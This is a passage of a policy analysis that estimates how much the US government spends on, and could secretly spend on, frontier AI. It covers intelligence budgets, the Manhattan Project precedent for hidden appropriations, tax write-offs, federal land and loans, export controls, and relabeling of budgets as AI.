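A government that is indifferent to AGI and one that relies on companies to build it would both have small AGI budgets, but the one relying on companies should favor frontier training over ordinary data centers. It would want something in return, such as reserved chips or the right to use the finished model. It would also make sacrifices elsewhere, such as giving up chip exports. If investors lost interest in frontier companies, it would step in, whereas an indifferent government would let them shrink.

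*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that a national AGI project would begin with the government helping companies with security, funding computing infrastructure and controlling chip exports, and says some of this is already happening. But a government might also do all three only to strengthen its technology industry and weaken China's military.

The President's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products suggests that the administration was not counting on frontier companies to deliver AGI. If it had been, it would have had a strong reason to settle the dispute with Anthropic quietly, although it might have thought the other companies were enough.

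### The secret budgets

The government has two main intelligence budgets. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for strategic intelligence at agencies such as the National Security Agency, while the Military Intelligence Program covers needs specific to the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to publish the national program's total but not its contents, as ODNI explains. These are the published totals, in billions of dollars:

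| | FY2024 appropriated | Latest appropriated | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Program | 76.5 | 73.3 (FY2025) | 81.9 |
| Military Intelligence Program | 29.8 | 30.9 (FY2026) | 50.0 |

The later national figures come from two ODNI releases, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025) and *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The military ones come from Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026) and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

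The two requests total $131.9 billion. A frontier-model project costing $1 billion would be less than 1% of that, too little to notice in the public totals. Other classified funding, including DARPA's project of nearly $1 billion and the Pentagon's $2.4 billion request for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", is outside these totals or may overlap with them.

The military intelligence request is $16.4 billion, or 49%, above the previous year's, and the Pentagon has not explained why, according to the Manchester Times' *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret*. According to the same article, the administration wants to increase defense spending as a whole by 44%. Military intelligence would therefore grow only slightly faster than the overall defense budget, so the jump needs no special explanation.

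Congress sees more of the budget than the public does. According to *Senate Report 119-51*, the intelligence committees work from a classified schedule that lists the amounts, and committee rules let any senator ask to read it. A senator who reads it could still overlook a project with an unremarkable name.

### How Congress paid for the bomb without knowing it

The Manhattan Project shows how far such concealment can go. Officials first paid for it with money Congress had given the Army Corps of Engineers for other work, but by 1944 they needed more than they could divert. War Secretary Henry Stimson and other officials secretly met a few congressional leaders, and Congress then approved $800 million for the bomb under the heading "expediting production". Only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for, according to *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How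 to Hide the Manhattan Project*. She searched the floor debate records and found no discussion of the item.

The federal government was spending about $90 billion a year at the time, so the hidden sum was about 0.9% of the total. Federal spending reached $5.52 trillion in the first nine months of FY2026, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). At that rate, 0.9% of a year's spending would be about $65 billion, more than the Pentagon's entire AI Arsenal request.

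The secret was becoming hard to keep long before the war ended. In a memo to Stimson, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, described a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's size and cost. The project employed 120,000 people and was struggling to recruit more, and legislators were hearing rumors of waste from their constituents. Patterson had just told a House subcommittee that the project had already spent $1.2 billion, but had declined to answer several other questions. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who investigated military waste, threatened to demand an inquiry. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and letting four trusted legislators visit the main sites.

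Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Officials hid what they were building, but they could not hide that it was huge. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the project needed rapid growth in staff and factories to succeed, but that growth also weakened its security.

### Could a frontier project hide today?

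A single training run would be easier to hide than a uranium plant. The 29,000 H100 chips that could complete 10²⁶ calculations in 100 days would need about 40 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. The National Security Agency's data center in Utah reportedly has a capacity of 65 megawatts, enough to power them.

The government may not need new chips, since El Capitan could complete such a run in two to five months. Outsiders would see the same building using about the same amount of electricity. The weapons scientists who normally use El Capitan would notice, since they would lose it for much of the year, but they all have security clearances.

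Keeping up with the leading companies would be much harder to hide. A computer with 200,000 new GPUs, like the one in Abilene, would need about 560 megawatts, more than half the output of a typical nuclear reactor. The utility would have to plan for it, and satellites could photograph the cooling equipment. At $60,000 per GPU, it would also cost $12 billion, or 9% of both intelligence requests combined. Officials could disguise the computer's purpose, as the Army did with the atomic bomb project, but probably not its existence. A publicly announced system such as the AI Arsenal would therefore be a better place to hide the work, because only people with clearances would know what was running on its chips.

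Staff could be the hardest part of a secret AGI project to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. An AGI project might need only a few hundred people, but the best candidates are well known in a small field, and former colleagues would wonder where they had gone. But AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so a researcher who stops publishing no longer attracts much attention.

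Many people in Congress told Edmondson that nobody there could keep such a secret now, because members want media attention. She is less sure, because senior members of the security committees tend to be discreet and only a few of them would need to know about a project.

Given all this, the government could build a single model in secret, but it is unlikely to be running a permanent secret rival to OpenAI. The easiest project to conceal would be one inside a company that already has the chips, power and staff. The government would then need to pay only for work the company would not have done anyway, and the earlier argument suggests it has little reason to pay at all.

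### The tax breaks of 2025

The 2025 reconciliation act did far more for data centers than any AI appropriation. Brosy, in *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*, gives the official cost estimates for its three most relevant provisions:

| Provision | Cost over ten years | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate write-off of equipment | $363 billion | Any business that buys equipment |
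| Immediate write-off of research costs | $141 billion | Any business that does research in the United States |
| Looser limit on deducting interest | $61 billion | Businesses with large debts |

The first provision lets a company deduct the full price of a machine from its taxable profit in the year it starts using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 million of servers saves $21 million in tax straight away. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total, but at $4.2 million a year. Getting the money earlier is worth about $2.6 million at 7% interest, or 2.6% of the price of the servers.

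The official estimates show the same pattern. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, expected the equipment write-off to cost $65.1 billion in FY2026 but only $15.9 billion in FY2034, because companies that deduct the full cost upfront have less to deduct later. The Tax Foundation, which supports the write-offs, stresses this point. But Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) argue in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* that a company can keep postponing the tax by continuing to buy equipment, so the benefit works like an interest-free loan that it may not repay for a very long time.

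AI companies are among those that benefit most. Servers, networking equipment and cooling systems all qualify for the full write-off, Quartz reports. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla saved $15.3 billion in 2025 through faster depreciation, Wamhoff and Gardner found. Groz (2026) puts Microsoft's saving at close to $12 billion. These savings total about $27 billion, more than six times what federal agencies counted as AI research that year. Some of the savings came from warehouses and car factories, and older rules already allowed part of them.

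A rough estimate of the benefit for 2026 is smaller, at about $12 billion, if 65% of the four largest buyers' planned $730 billion of capex goes on qualifying equipment and the write-off is worth 2.6% of the price. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the equipment is abroad and not every company has enough taxable profit to use the whole deduction.

The act also changed the government's overall income. Corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of FY2026, The Fiscal Times reports. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* for March (2026) linked an earlier part of this fall to larger deductions for investment. The receipts do not show how much of the fall was due to AI.

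President Trump praised the equipment write-off in a speech about AI policy, so officials were clearly aware that it would help AI companies. But it treats a server that trains a frontier model the same as a server that streams films or a tank in a brewery. It is therefore good evidence that the government wants companies to invest, but almost no evidence of its aims for AGI. The research write-off is slightly more relevant, since it covers the salaries of AI researchers. But companies could also use it for research they had already done, which it cannot have caused. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla saved $13.8 billion this way in 2025.

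The third provision may matter more for AI than its cost suggests, because companies increasingly borrow to build data centers. The CHIPS Act's tax credit is more targeted than any of the three, but it subsidizes every kind of chip factory.

### Land, loans, permits and export controls

The government can also help developers by removing obstacles, and two executive orders reveal more about its aims than the tax law does. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to lease federal land for data centers capable of training frontier models. Developers would pay the full cost, so the plan needed almost no appropriation. One would expect this kind of policy from a government that wanted AGI and preferred companies to pay for it.

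Six months later President Trump replaced it with an order covering AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the power equipment and chip factories that support them. A data center can now qualify by running finished models for customers, without training any. The change made the support larger and less specific to AGI. The Energy Department has since picked four of its sites for data centers, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Idaho National Laboratory.

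Neither order puts a dollar value on the land or the faster permits. If a data center would earn $1 billion a year, opening it six months early is worth up to $500 million to the company, while the government pays only for staff time.

The published value of a loan overstates its cost to the government. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. If Constellation repays the loan, the government loses at most the difference between the interest it charged and the market rate. A difference of one percentage point would come to $10 million a year. The loan helps data centers, but other industries, such as steelmaking, could use the reactor's power just as well.

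Export controls focus more narrowly on frontier AI. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and *Sovereign by necessity* cites a decision to extend export controls to advanced AI models. The controls cost the government very little, and no official estimate exists of their value to American AI companies. Chipmakers bear much of the cost. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after a new rule blocked sales of one of its chips to China.

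A sacrifice like this could reveal an AGI aim, although slowing China's military is reason enough for the controls. The administration has also been willing to relax them. In December 2025 President Trump said NVIDIA could sell China its H200, a much stronger chip, if the government got 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. But a government determined to reach AGI first would be reluctant to let its main rival buy the hardware in return for a fee.

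Ending a regulation costs even less. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* notes that the only binding federal rule aimed at frontier AI, which required companies to share safety test results with the government, is no longer in force. Removing it helped frontier companies in particular, but the administration has cut regulation in many industries.

### Labels, districts and contractors

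Budgets can also make a government look more interested in AI than it is. When the White House tells agencies to put AI first, a manager who describes a project as AI has a better chance of keeping its funding. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of AGI and of rivalry with China similarly serves to justify larger projects such as Stargate, a $500 billion private plan for data centers that President Trump endorsed. If so, some people talk about AGI because they want data centers.

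The research tax break shows how broadly a label can be applied when it is profitable. Wamhoff and Gardner found a brewery and a sausage company among the businesses that lobbied for the tax break. Neither case involves AI, but the incentive to apply a profitable label broadly is the same.

For AI itself, the best evidence is the NITRD crosscut. Its AI total for FY2024 grew by $934 million after the year ended, partly because of NIH's higher ratio. The Energy Department's first Genesis awards are another likely case, since the department had almost certainly planned most of them before the President's order.

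Relabeling a grant as AI can be honest. A team that analyzed medical scans with ordinary statistics in 2018 may well use neural networks now, and its grant should count as AI. An auditor could check whether the work changed by comparing the grant's plans, staff and equipment before and after the relabeling. If only the label changed, the government has not moved any money towards AI.

Local interests can also distort the totals. If a few of the one-time projects that Congress put in NIST's FY2026 budget had been AI laboratories at universities in powerful members' states, NIST's AI spending would have risen sharply for reasons that had little to do with AI.

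Contractors have similar incentives. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance request includes three times as much money for leased sites and containers as for the software that lets drones work together. A company that makes containers therefore has at least as much reason to lobby for the programme as one that makes AI.
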